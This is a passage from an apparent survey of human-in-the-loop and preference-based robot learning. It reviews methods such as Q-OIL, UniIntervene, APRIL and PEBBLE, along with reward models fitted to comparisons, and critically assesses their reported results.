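Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades as takeovers become rare, leaving no lasting bias. This seems too strong, because old takeovers stay in the store with their bonuses, which average out only if the robot later takes similar actions without help. The imitation weight does not fade.

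In simulation, Q-OIL, which uses separate critics, performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

### Q-OIL with real users

Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, lifting a block and moving a can, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed fewer takeovers than the other methods. HG-DAgger made some progress, but HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed.

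The comparison between Q-OIL and HIL-SERL used only 8,000 training steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. In the original HIL-SERL experiments, tasks with published step counts took between 18,000 and 50,000. The comparison therefore shows that Q-OIL learns faster at the start, but it doesn't show that HIL-SERL would have failed with more training.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had one person supervise a real robot arm as it learned three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. They report success rates 10 to 50% higher than those of the baselines, with almost 30% less human effort.

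Q-OIL was also used to improve a large pretrained model that controls two robot arms from camera images. The baseline was the same learner without the bonus, so the comparison isolates the bonus's effect.

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with bonus | Human control without bonus | Human control with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 25.2% | 18.1% |
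| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bag result is convincing for the two policies tested, but the coffee result could be chance.

Q-OIL's advantage also depends on the quality of the takeovers. With flawless simulated teachers, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teachers, whose own success rates were 42 to 58%.

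### Rescued mistakes and imperfect driving

A critic can reward mistakes even without a bonus. If a person rescues a failing attempt and the robot succeeds, the critic passes some of the value of that success back to the actions that caused the trouble. PACT, the method of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, looks for a stretch before the takeover where estimated progress fell and lowers the critic's targets there. The reduction is

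max(Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_human), 0)

at the end of the stretch and smaller for earlier steps. If the critic values the robot's action at 0.6 and the person's at 0.5, the last target falls by 0.1.

On five real tasks, PACT achieved an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. Much of the gain in success came from one difficult assembly task, where the rate rose from 10% to 62.5%. On the other four tasks, the average rose from 70% to 87.5%.

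PACT assumes that the person's action is better than the robot's, which was often untrue in the Q-OIL pilot. In those cases, PACT could penalize the robot for a correct action. Limiting the penalty to stretches where progress fell offers some protection against this.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human actions to define a region to search. A network learns how closely an action resembles what people did in similar states. Inside the region, the policy follows the critic with no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, the method pulls the policy back towards a reference action learned from successful human experience.

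On a cable-routing task, the policy reached 90% success after about 70 minutes. Adding an imitation penalty inside the region left it at 45%, although each figure comes from a single run. The boundary can also hurt performance. On a gear-assembly task, removing it raised success from 95% to 100%.

### Handing takeovers to a machine

If people step in mainly because progress has stalled, a program might be able to do some of it for them. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train a network to estimate the task's value V from camera images and compute

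R = (1 − V) Σᵢ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago and the sum covers the last eight steps. A second network predicts R, and the system takes over when the prediction is at least zero. If the value has been stuck at 0.4, R is about +0.017 and the system steps in. If it has been rising by 0.01 per step, R is −0.017 and the policy continues. To recover, the system finds a similar past situation, looks up a better state that followed it, and steers towards that state. People can still take over when this fails.

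| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations per task | 54% | None |
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with a failure predictor and learned recovery | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

Deng and colleagues report 57% fewer human interventions and 8.6% higher success than with plain HIL-SERL, in which people do all the rescuing. The gain in success is seven percentage points, from 81 to 88 successes in 100 test attempts, which could be chance. Compared with the other automated method, theirs reduces human control by 41%.

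The savings also exclude the earlier recordings from which UniIntervene learns its value estimates and recovery moves. For the memory-card task, these recordings yielded 40,742 overlapping segments, which implies at least about that many recorded steps. The original HIL-SERL system learned a similar task, on a different robot, in 32,000 steps. UniIntervene therefore makes most sense where such recordings already exist.

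A follow-up from the same group, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), supports the reduction in human control but not the gain in success. In its results, UniIntervene and HIL-SERL both average 83.7% success, but people control 18.8% of steps with UniIntervene and 54.0% with HIL-SERL. The reduction is hard to measure precisely because the two methods' figures may come from different periods. On two tasks that appear in both papers, UniIntervene's human-control rates are the same as before, while HIL-SERL's are much higher.

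Lin and colleagues' system learns when to leave the policy alone, when to steer the robot back to a demonstrated path and when to run a controller programmed for the task. It also makes the policy work unassisted at regular intervals, so that early reliance on help does not hide later improvement. They report 89.7% success with people in control for only 0.77% of steps. Some of the human work is done before training, because the system needs demonstrations and a suitable controller to start.

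### How strong a baseline is HIL-SERL?

Most of these methods measure themselves against HIL-SERL, but its results vary enormously between papers.

| Paper | HIL-SERL's average success | New method's average success |
|---|---|---|
| Original HIL-SERL paper | 100% | |
| UniIntervene | 81% | 88% |
| UniIntervene++ | 84% | 90% |
| PACT | 58% | 82.5% |
| ReF-HIL | 5% | 96% |

The tasks and robots differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. Short training probably explains part of the spread. ReF-HIL reached 90% success on its five tasks within 18 to 63 minutes, while the original HIL-SERL tasks took one to six hours. But HIL-SERL trained for over 140 minutes on PACT's assembly task and still succeeded only 10% of the time, so training time doesn't explain all of the spread. The supervisor's skill may also matter, since Luo, Xu and colleagues found that HIL-SERL improved faster when people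 made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

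## Learning a policy from a few dozen well-chosen comparisons

A takeover requires someone who can drive the robot, and a correction requires someone who knows which way an action should change. In a swarm of small robots whose goal concerns the whole group, people may not know what a single robot should do at a given moment, but they can still watch two attempts and say which was better. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, built a policy search that uses only such judgements.

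The learner fits a model to a person's comparisons, uses the model to guide the search, and shows the person only the most promising policies. This requires fewer comparisons than asking about every candidate.

### From rankings to a new policy

The method repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs a new policy while the person watches.
2. The person ranks it against the earlier ones.
3. The learner fits a utility, a function that scores behaviour, to all the rankings so far.
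4. The learner tries out new policies without the person, scores them with the utility, and picks the best for the next demonstration.

The learner describes behaviour by grouping similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, and it doesn't need to be told what the clusters mean. The robot in the experiments had eight infrared sensors and two motors, so each time step produced ten numbers. If these differed too much from every existing cluster, the learner started a new one. It represents a rollout as a list u of the fraction of time spent in each cluster, and the rollout's utility is a weighted sum, w·u.

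The search in step 4 makes seven random variations of the current best parameter vector, runs each one, keeps the best and repeats this ten times. It adds a bonus for visiting clusters that no earlier demonstration visited, because the utility gives those clusters zero weight and would never lead the robot to them. The bonus grows after a successful demonstration and shrinks after a failure.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze, with a program in place of the person. The program preferred the policy that got closer to the far end or arrived sooner. Over 41 runs, the robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations. The same kind of search needed 140 when it used the program's preferences directly. In a second task, where two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the saving was about tenfold.

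These figures count only the policies that the expert saw. Each demonstration also required 70 unseen rollouts, so the 39 demonstrations in the maze took about 2,700 rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as the direct search. Ranking a policy among all the earlier ones also takes more than one yes-or-no answer. Sorting 39 policies by repeatedly halving the list takes up to 171 pairwise comparisons. The method therefore gave the expert less behaviour to watch, but not necessarily fewer judgements to make, and it greatly increased the robot's running time.

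### Why the utility scores behaviour and not parameters

Fitting the utility directly to θ would be simpler, since the search could then score a candidate policy without running it. Akrour and colleagues tried this in the maze, but it gave no speed-up over asking the expert directly.

The main reason is that a small change in θ can change behaviour abruptly. Unlike the log-linear policies described earlier, the maze robot's policy was a deterministic neural network with 121 weights. If the robot turns right at a wall when one output is positive and left when it is negative, changing that output from 0.01 to −0.01 sends it into a different part of the maze. Two nearly identical parameter vectors can therefore be at opposite ends of the ranking.

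Conversely, swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes θ but not the behaviour. The maze network had ten hidden neurons, so every policy had about 3.6 million equivalent versions. A weighted sum of parameters fitted to a few dozen rankings cannot give all of these versions the same value.

Scoring behaviour avoids both problems, but no formula gives the θ that produces a desired behaviour. The learner has to run each candidate to see which clusters it visits, which is why the method needs so many unseen rollouts.

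### Choosing the next demonstration

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, kept this description of behaviour but simplified the question and improved the choice of demonstration. The expert now says only whether the new rollout is better than the best one so far. The learner finds the weights w that minimise

F(w) = ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ

subject to w·u_better − w·u_worse ≥ 1 − ξ for every answer. The preferred rollout should win by at least 1, and ξ ≥ 0 measures how far the weights fall short of this. The constant C, which was 100 in the experiments, sets the price of a shortfall. The first term keeps the weights small, which picks out a single solution when many would fit.

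Suppose there are three clusters: clear path, near a wall and near another robot. Rollout A divides its time among them in the proportions (0.6, 0.4, 0), and rollout B in the proportions (0.2, 0.8, 0). The expert prefers A. The smallest weights that satisfy this preference are (1.25, −1.25, 0), which give A a utility of 0.25 and B −0.75.

The learner should choose the next demonstration by the expected value of the better of the old and new policies, rather than by the new policy's average value, because it can keep the old policy if the new one disappoints. Suppose the best policy so far is worth 5 and a candidate is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. The candidate's average value is only 4, but keeping the better of the two is worth (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 on average. This second average is the expected utility of selection, and computing it exactly means averaging over every w consistent with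 the answers.

APRIL approximates it by fitting the weights twice for each candidate rollout, once as if the expert preferred it (w₊) and once as if the expert preferred the current best (w₋):

score = (w₊·u_new)/F(w₊) + (w₋·u_best)/F(w₋)

Dividing by F is a substitute for weighting each answer by its probability. An answer that conflicts with earlier ones has a large F, so it gets little weight. A candidate policy's score is the average over its rollouts.

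The table applies this to three possible successors to A.

| Candidate's time in each cluster | Utility under the current weights | APRIL's score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0): always on a clear path | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8): mostly near another robot | 0 | 0.61 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0): slightly clearer path than A | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The utility alone would rank the second candidate last, even below A, because no rollout has visited the third cluster. APRIL scores this candidate almost as high as the first because either answer about it would be plausible. The third candidate scores low because it is so similar to A that only very large weights could separate them by the required margin.

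On artificial problems, this approximation performed about as well as averaging over 10,000 sampled weight vectors. Choosing candidates at random caught up as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

### Mountain car and cancer dosing

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on mountain car, the hill-climbing task described earlier, and on a simulated 12-month cancer treatment. The treatment policy sets a drug dose between 0 and 1 each month. Doses above 0.5 shrink the tumour but add toxicity, and the patient may die. The policies were neural networks with 37 parameters for the car and 397 for the treatment. The results are averages over 101 runs.

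A program simulated the expert. Between two cars, it chose the one that reached the top sooner or got closer to it, and between two patients, the one with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end.

One baseline was inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration and looks for a reward function that explains it. It found the best policy in its second iteration on the treatment task and after an average of seven on the car task. APRIL matched it after about 15 rankings on both tasks, without seeing a good demonstration. This is striking because 15 yes-or-no answers carry at most 15 bits of information.

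APRIL also did far better than CMA-ES, an unguided optimiser that resembles the cross-entropy method, but this comparison is less informative. With its standard default settings, CMA-ES tries 14 policies before each update when there are 37 parameters, and 21 when there are 397, so after 15 trials it would have made at most one update. APRIL had also tried many policies that the expert never saw, and on the treatment task it ran each of these 11 times to estimate its score. If both methods had used the same number of rollouts, the gap would probably have been much smaller.

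### Inferring the expert's policy

APRIL's expert has to watch entire rollouts, which lasted up to 1,000 steps in the car task. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) uses short clips instead. Both clips in a question start from the same state, and most clips in the experiments lasted ten steps.

Their method also has a different target. It assumes that the expert has some policy θ* in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like what θ* would have done. Let d(clip, θ) be the average difference between a clip and the clips that policy θ produces from the same start, adding up the distances between states and actions at every step. Then

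P(clip 1 preferred | θ) = Φ((d(clip 2, θ) − d(clip 1, θ)) / σ)

This is the probit model with closeness to the expert's policy in place of return. The learner starts from a normal distribution over θ centred on zero and uses Bayes' rule to update it after each answer.

Suppose there are only two candidate policies, equally likely at first. From position 0, "go" moves 0.6 to the right at each step and "stay" does not move. The expert compares a clip of each, two steps long, and σ = 1. Counting only positions, the clips differ by 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. If the expert has "go" in mind, the probability of preferring the moving clip is Φ(1.8), or 0.964. If the expert has "stay" in mind, it is 0.036. The expert prefers the moving clip, so

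P(go | answer) = (0.5 × 0.964) / (0.5 × 0.964 + 0.5 × 0.036) = 0.964

Suppose the second clip had instead moved 0.5 per step. The two clips would differ by only 0.3, and the same answer would raise the probability of "go" from 0.5 to 0.618. The original question gives about 0.78 bits of information on average and this one about 0.04, so one good question can replace about 19 poor ones.

Real policies have continuous parameters, so the learner cannot list the candidates. Wilson and colleagues draw samples of θ with Hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to move towards probable values. The slope of d comes from the same identity as the policy gradient:

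∇d(clip, θ) = E[difference × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The paper has a minus sign in front of the average, which contradicts its definition of d and must be a misprint. After the last question, the learner keeps the most probable θ among its samples.

Each time the learner computes the slope, it estimates this average by running the policy θ in a simulator from the start state of every question asked so far. With 50 questions, 20 simulated clips per question and 10,000 slope calculations, one round of sampling takes ten million clips. The method therefore saves questions but not environment samples. This is workable with a fast simulator, but would be impractical for a real robot without a good simulation.

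### Two rules for choosing questions

Wilson and colleagues propose two ways to find informative questions. The first, query by disagreement, draws a start state and two policies from the current posterior. If clips from the two policies differ enough on average, it asks the expert to compare a pair of them; otherwise it draws again. The threshold is 1.645σ, the difference at which the expert would answer correctly 95% of the time if both policies were deterministic and one were the expert's own. The go-or-stay question, with a difference of 1.8, is just above the threshold.

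The second rule, expected belief change, generates a set of possible questions and works out how far each possible answer would shift the posterior. For discrete candidates, the size of the shift is

V = Σ |P(θ) − P(θ | answer)|

The rule averages V over the two answers, weighted by how likely each is, and selects the question with the highest average. In the example, V is 0.93 for the first question and 0.24 for the second, whichever answer the expert gives. This rule took about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement and did slightly better on three of the four tasks.

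A learner that chooses questions only because it cannot predict their answers can easily choose poor ones. An answer may be unpredictable because the two candidate policies confidently predict opposite answers, as with the go-or-stay question, or because the expert can hardly tell two similar clips apart. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a similar rule for preference models in general: a comparison is informative when the options differ strongly in their features and the answer is not almost certain in advance.

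### Where choosing helped and where it did not

Wilson and colleagues compared both rules with a random rule that drew two policies from the original distribution, which no answers had updated. A program answered the questions using a nearly optimal hand-designed policy.

| Task | Policy parameters | Benefit of choosing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 16 | 50 chosen questions did better than 500 random ones |
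| Cart-pole | 12 | Large |
| Acrobot (swing a two-link robot into a handstand) | 12 | Slight |
| Bicycle balancing | 100 | Slight |

In the first two tasks, large regions of the parameter space produce almost the same behaviour. For example, most random policies for the car might leave it rocking near the bottom of the valley. Random questions therefore tended to show two clips that were hard to tell apart, and later questions resembled earlier ones. The chosen questions showed two clips with clearly different behaviour.

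In the acrobot task, random questions identified the expert's policy after only 25 answers, so choosing questions more carefully could have saved few answers. The bicycle task has more parameters, but Wilson and colleagues had already made its questions informative by other means. Most positions of a bicycle lead to a fall whatever the rider does, so they started every clip close to balance. From there, good and bad policies quickly look different, and good ones are not rare. They also used longer clips of 300 steps, which is a few seconds of riding.

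Choosing questions thus seems to help most when random pairs are usually uninformative and the designer has not already removed the uninformative ones. In mountain car, some of the tenfold saving may come from comparing increasingly plausible policies rather than from selecting which ones to compare, because the random rule did not use earlier answers, while the other two rules drew their policies from the updated posterior. A baseline that drew pairs from the posterior without further selection would have separated the two effects.

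The program that answered the comparisons also followed the response model that the learner assumed, including the form of its errors. A person might depart from that model, for example by judging a clip on whether the car seems to be getting anywhere rather than on its step-by-step distance from an ideal run.

### Learning how reliable the person is

A person's mistakes can make both 2012 methods perform worse. APRIL penalizes conflicts between answers but does not estimate how often the person errs, and Wilson and colleagues fixed the noise level σ in advance. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) treats the person's reliability as unknown. In its model, people answer correctly when the utilities differ by more than a threshold δ. Below δ, the chance of a correct answer falls linearly, reaching one half when the utilities are equal. With δ = 1, for example,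 a difference of 0.5 gives a correct answer 75% of the time.

The learner does not know δ and supposes that it could be anything from 0 to M. Averaging over these values gives a simple formula for the probability of a correct answer at a difference z between 0 and M:

½ + (z/2M)(1 + log(M/z))

For z = 0.5 and M = 1, this is 0.92. A larger M means that the learner expects more mistakes.

In a simulated grid world, the user made more mistakes when the learner set M too high, assuming the user was less reliable than they were, even though the user's actual reliability had not changed. This assumption slows learning, so the learner continues to show poor behaviours, which are hard to rank. The early questions matter most for the same reason.

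The 2014 method also needed fewer answers than Wilson's, with two instead of about 15 on cart-pole and 15 instead of about 20 on the bicycle. Akrour and colleagues attribute the bicycle result to learning a utility with fewer parameters than Wilson's policy. The cart-pole result depended on a model of the system estimated beforehand from 33,000 recorded steps, and on a utility in which one of the nine features was already centred on the balanced position. The learner needed only two answers to identify that feature as important.

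The same group also tried preference learning on physical robots. The Nao, a small humanoid robot, learned to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, after 10 interactions in a task with 13 states and after 24 interactions in a task with 20 states. The shorter paper *On-board Robot Interactive Training* describes tests on small wheeled robots called e-pucks.

### Fewer questions without a simulator

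Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of unseen rollouts. Their learner collects ten rollouts, asks for a comparison between one with high predicted utility and the best so far, refits the utility, and updates the policy from all the steps it has stored. Each stored action gets a weight of

exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / η)

where V(s) is a baseline for the state, so the difference plays the role of an advantage. The learner sets η so that the new policy stays close to the old one. This keeps some randomness in the policy, and with it some variety in the rollouts.

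The bicycle experiment used only 250 rollouts of 50 steps each, over 25 rounds. In the acrobot task, after 15 rounds and 150 rollouts, the learned policy took about 211 steps to reach the goal, compared with 385 for an earlier preference-based method. Because random policies rarely reached the goal, Wirth and colleagues helped the acrobot learner by ensuring that every run produced a usable preference in the first three rounds. Their method also outperformed the one in *Programming by Feedback* on that paper's grid world.

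They conclude that complicated ways of directing exploration may be unnecessary if the policy changes slowly enough. The results are consistent with this, but the study did not compare ways of choosing questions, and its learner still favoured rollouts with high predicted utility. The feedback was again simulated. The study had no unguided baseline, so it does not show how many rollouts the preferences saved.

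### Recent tests of active choice

A more recent paper, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026), compares chosen and random questions directly. Its experiments tuned the parameters of a controller's cost function. At every step, the controller plans a short way ahead and picks the plan with the lowest cost. It had to bring three masses connected by springs to rest, and a program marked whichever run settled sooner as preferred.

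The learner started with 20 labelled pairs of runs and chose 20 more from a pool of 280. It scored each pair by multiplying the uncertainty of the predicted answer by a measure of variety. This measure adds the distance from the nearest labelled pair to the distance between the two runs in the pair. It includes the second distance to avoid pairs that are uncertain only because their runs are nearly identical.

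With 40 labels, the controller did about as well as one trained on all 300. The program preferred it from 101 of 200 starting states, and the masses settled in 8.5 steps on average instead of 8.9. Forty labels on randomly chosen comparisons gave a worse controller. However, after each new label the learner produced two versions of the controller and kept the one that settled the masses faster in tests. As El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge, a person would have to make that choice in practice, which would add at least 20 comparisons.

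In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose comparisons in batches, so that several people can answer at once, and prove guarantees for the resulting policy. Choosing comparisons carefully may matter less when almost any pair is informative. For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests that random pairs may be good enough, because they come from a capable model and closely match what it currently produces.

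A poor selection rule can also do worse than chance. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated people using an exoskeleton, a powered frame that assists walking. The learner had to learn how each user valued eight outcomes of a control setting, and it succeeded if it correctly predicted 90% of a balanced set of new comparisons.

| Rule for choosing questions | Answers needed |
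|---|---|
| Random | 958 |
| Mutual information | 563 |
| Lookahead | 413 |

The mutual-information rule selects the question whose answer should reveal the most about the user's values. Its advantage shrank as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes tested, it needed more answers than choosing questions at random. Park and Collins think the rule kept selecting questions about regions with little data, where the fitted models disagreed only because they extrapolated differently.

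The lookahead rule considers how an answer would reduce uncertainty about other settings the learner might want to compare later. It also allows for the learner not being sure how a setting will affect a particular user until that user has tried it. Its advantage held as the number of outcomes grew. When the learner used what it had learned to pick the best setting from the full range, the two rules did about equally well, but lookahead did better when new restrictions ruled out part of the range, as might happen with a different device.

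The number of answers also depends heavily on the precision required. On comparisons that excluded the closest calls, lookahead reached 90% after about 50 answers instead of 413. At two minutes of walking per answer, 50 answers take less than two hours and 413 take almost 14.

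## Reward models fitted to comparisons

The early preference methods mostly trained small policies. A neural network that learns to play a video game from the screen may need tens of millions of steps, and nobody could watch more than a small fraction of them. Researchers therefore fit a second network, the reward model, to a person's comparisons of short clips. The reward model predicts how good each step is, so training can continue without a person watching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this work for deep networks, and most later systems follow its design.

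### The loop and its loss

The learner starts with an untrained policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy and cut short clips from its rollouts.
2. Show pairs of clips to a person, who picks the better one.
3. Fit the reward model to the comparisons.
4. Train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the predicted rewards.

In the 2017 system these steps ran in parallel. The clips lasted one to two seconds. People could also call a pair a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or say they couldn't tell, in which case the system dropped the pair.

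A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one clip. Maximum likelihood picks the reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable, which means minimising

L = −Σ log P(preferred clip beats the other)

Suppose the predicted rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the steps of one clip and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for the steps of a second. The clips' scores are 1.2 and 0.4, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is P = 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if they do prefer the first clip and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if they prefer the second. The slope of the loss with respect to each predicted reward has magnitude one minus the predicted probability of the person's answer. If they prefer the first clip, a gradient step raises each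 reward in that clip and lowers each reward in the second, in proportion to 0.31. If they prefer the second, the step reverses direction and is proportional to 0.69.

The loss has the same gradient with respect to the predicted reward at every step in a clip, so one comparison cannot show which step mattered. The network has to learn that from what the preferred clips have in common. REINFORCE has the same problem with returns, but it spreads credit over a whole rollout instead of a second or two.

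Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, P becomes 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.67. Every answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, so a wrong answer adds at most 3.0 to the loss. Under the plain model, a wrong answer on a pair whose scores differ by 10 adds 10. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs for which the three predictions varied most.

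### Simulated robots and Atari games

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Christiano and colleagues hid the game scores and removed the signals that mark the end of an episode, since both would have revealed information about the goal. Contractors answered most of the human comparisons, spending three to five seconds on each. As baselines, a second set of runs used answers from a program that knew the true reward, and a third trained directly on that reward.

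| Task | Result with synthetic comparisons, relative to training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | Nearly as good with 700, slightly better with 1,400 |
| BeamRider, Pong | As good or close with 3,300 |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Eventually close, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clearly improved, but never as good |
| Enduro | Learned with difficulty, as did training on the true reward |

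People answered 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. On most games, human answers did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often matched runs with 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

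Human feedback worked better than the true reward in Enduro, a driving game that awards points for overtaking. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards the car in front. On the four-legged Ant robot, human answers clearly outperformed synthetic ones because people were told to prefer an upright robot, which helped. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robot tasks.

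The Atari runs lasted 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play. The 5,500 comparisons covered about 275,000 of those steps, roughly half a percent. The robot runs seem to have lasted several million steps, since the labelling rate was due to halve after two million. Christiano and colleagues say the method reduces the required human interaction about a thousandfold compared with having a person judge every step. It used as many steps as training on the true reward and usually learned no faster. A reward model therefore mainly saves labels, and it saves trials only where the task's own reward is a poor guide.

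Fitting a reward model to comparisons also makes it possible to learn tasks that have no reward function. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. By their estimate, 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing, so using fewer labels would not have made the whole process much cheaper.

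### Exploring before asking, and relabelling old steps

A person can teach an untrained robot little by comparing two clips of it twitching on the floor. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the robot explore for 10,000 steps before asking for any comparisons. During this phase, its reward is the logarithm of the distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. Unfamiliar states earn the highest reward, so the first clips show varied behaviour.

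PEBBLE also reuses past experience. Christiano's team had chosen policy-gradient methods, which discard old steps, because a reward computed by an earlier reward model may be wrong under the current one. PEBBLE uses an actor-critic method with a replay buffer and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted answers matched its underlying actor-critic method trained on the true reward. The older approach, rebuilt with PPO, a newer policy-gradient method, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 answers. On the four-legged task, relabelling improved the results considerably and exploration improved them further. Choosing pairs by uncertainty helped on that task but not on the two simpler ones.

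Lee and colleagues then gave the feedback themselves and taught the one-legged robot to backflip with 50 comparisons. The 2017 system had used 900, although both teams judged success from videos. Lee and colleagues also found that a two-legged robot trained on a hand-written reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, and they corrected this with 200 comparisons. The method used more feedback on robot-arm tasks, where the maximum budgets ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 scripted answers. At four seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person about 56 hours.

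### Planning to learn: UBP2

PEBBLE stops exploring deliberately once the questions begin. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, keep going for as long as they can still ask. Their system learns to predict how the environment responds to actions and plans with those predictions. At each step it imagines sequences of 7 or 11 actions, refines them with the cross-entropy method, and carries out the first action of the best one. A sequence of H actions scores

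Σₜ γᵗ(r + λ₁σ_r + λ₂σ_d) + γᴴ(q + λ₃σ_q)

where r is the predicted reward and q the predicted value of everything after the plan ends. Each σ measures the uncertainty of a prediction, which the system estimates from several copies of each network: σ_r for the reward, σ_d for the environment's response and σ_q for the later value. The robot therefore seeks out behaviour that might be good and that it cannot yet predict. Once the label budget is spent, an ordinary policy takes over.

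The tests used ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with a million steps and between 500 and 10,000 simulated labels per task. Averaged over training, UBP2 succeeded 76.1% of the time. The same planner without the uncertainty bonuses or the new rule for choosing questions reached 62.6%, and two methods without planning, RUNE and MRN, reached 60.8% and 61.6%. These averages include early training, so they depend on how soon a method learns as well as on its final success rate. The gain was large for opening a drawer (77.7% against 43.7% for the next best method) and negligible for sweeping an object into a hole (36.4% against 35.5%). On one of two tasks with camera images, a method without planning did better than UBP2.

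Removing only the bonus for uncertain rewards barely changed the average, at 75.5%, but removing only the bonus for uncertain environment responses lowered it to 69.8%. UBP2's gain thus seems to come more from learning how the environment responds than from learning what the person wants.

Its rule for choosing questions also mattered, since the average fell to 69.3% without it, but why it works is unclear. The rule ranks pairs by the mean plus the spread of the probabilities that the reward models give to the first clip winning. A pair that every model gives 0.95 therefore outranks one that half the models give 0.2 and half give 0.8, although an answer about the second pair would be far more informative. The rule may work because it favours pairs in which at least one clip shows good behaviour.

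### Ten questions about a fixed dataset

If recordings of a robot already exist, a learner can train a policy without new rollouts. It collects comparisons between recorded clips, fits a reward model to them, labels the whole dataset with predicted rewards, and trains the policy on the labeled data. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten comparisons per task.

Their method trains several reward models and a value function V for each. It then asks about the pair of trajectories that maximises

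|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

Suppose one value function gives A and B values of 8 and 3, and another gives them 4 and 6. The functions differ by 4 on A and −3 on B, so the expression is |4 − (−3)| = 7, and the answer will show which function ranks the trajectories correctly. If the second function gave 4 and −1 instead, the expression would be |4 − 4| = 0. The two functions would still give each trajectory different values, but both would put A ahead by 5, so the answer could not distinguish between them.

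OPRIDE averaged a normalised score of 65.3 over ten Meta-World tasks. The best alternative, which also chooses informative questions, scored 57.0, and a method that picks pairs on which its reward models disagree scored 30.4. On maze tasks, OPRIDE's lead over the best alternative was smaller, 56.8 to 52.8. In a separate test on seven tasks that changed only the choice of questions, the average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement and 83 with OPRIDE's questions.

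Yang and colleagues also trained policies on the same recordings with a reward of zero for every step. Such a policy can still do fairly well, because training on fixed data keeps it close to the recorded behaviour. Four tasks appear in both sets of results:

| Task | Zero reward | Ten answers, pairs chosen by disagreement | Ten answers, OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
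| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

On the push task, the answers to OPRIDE's ten questions barely helped. On three of the four tasks, training with a reward model fitted to poorly chosen questions gave much worse results than training with no reward. Comparisons with such baselines make OPRIDE look better than it is, although its results on the sweep task show that ten good questions can help a lot. The saving also depends on recordings that already contain some competent behaviour, and about 5% of this dataset came from a scripted controller with added noise.

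### Representations learned without reward

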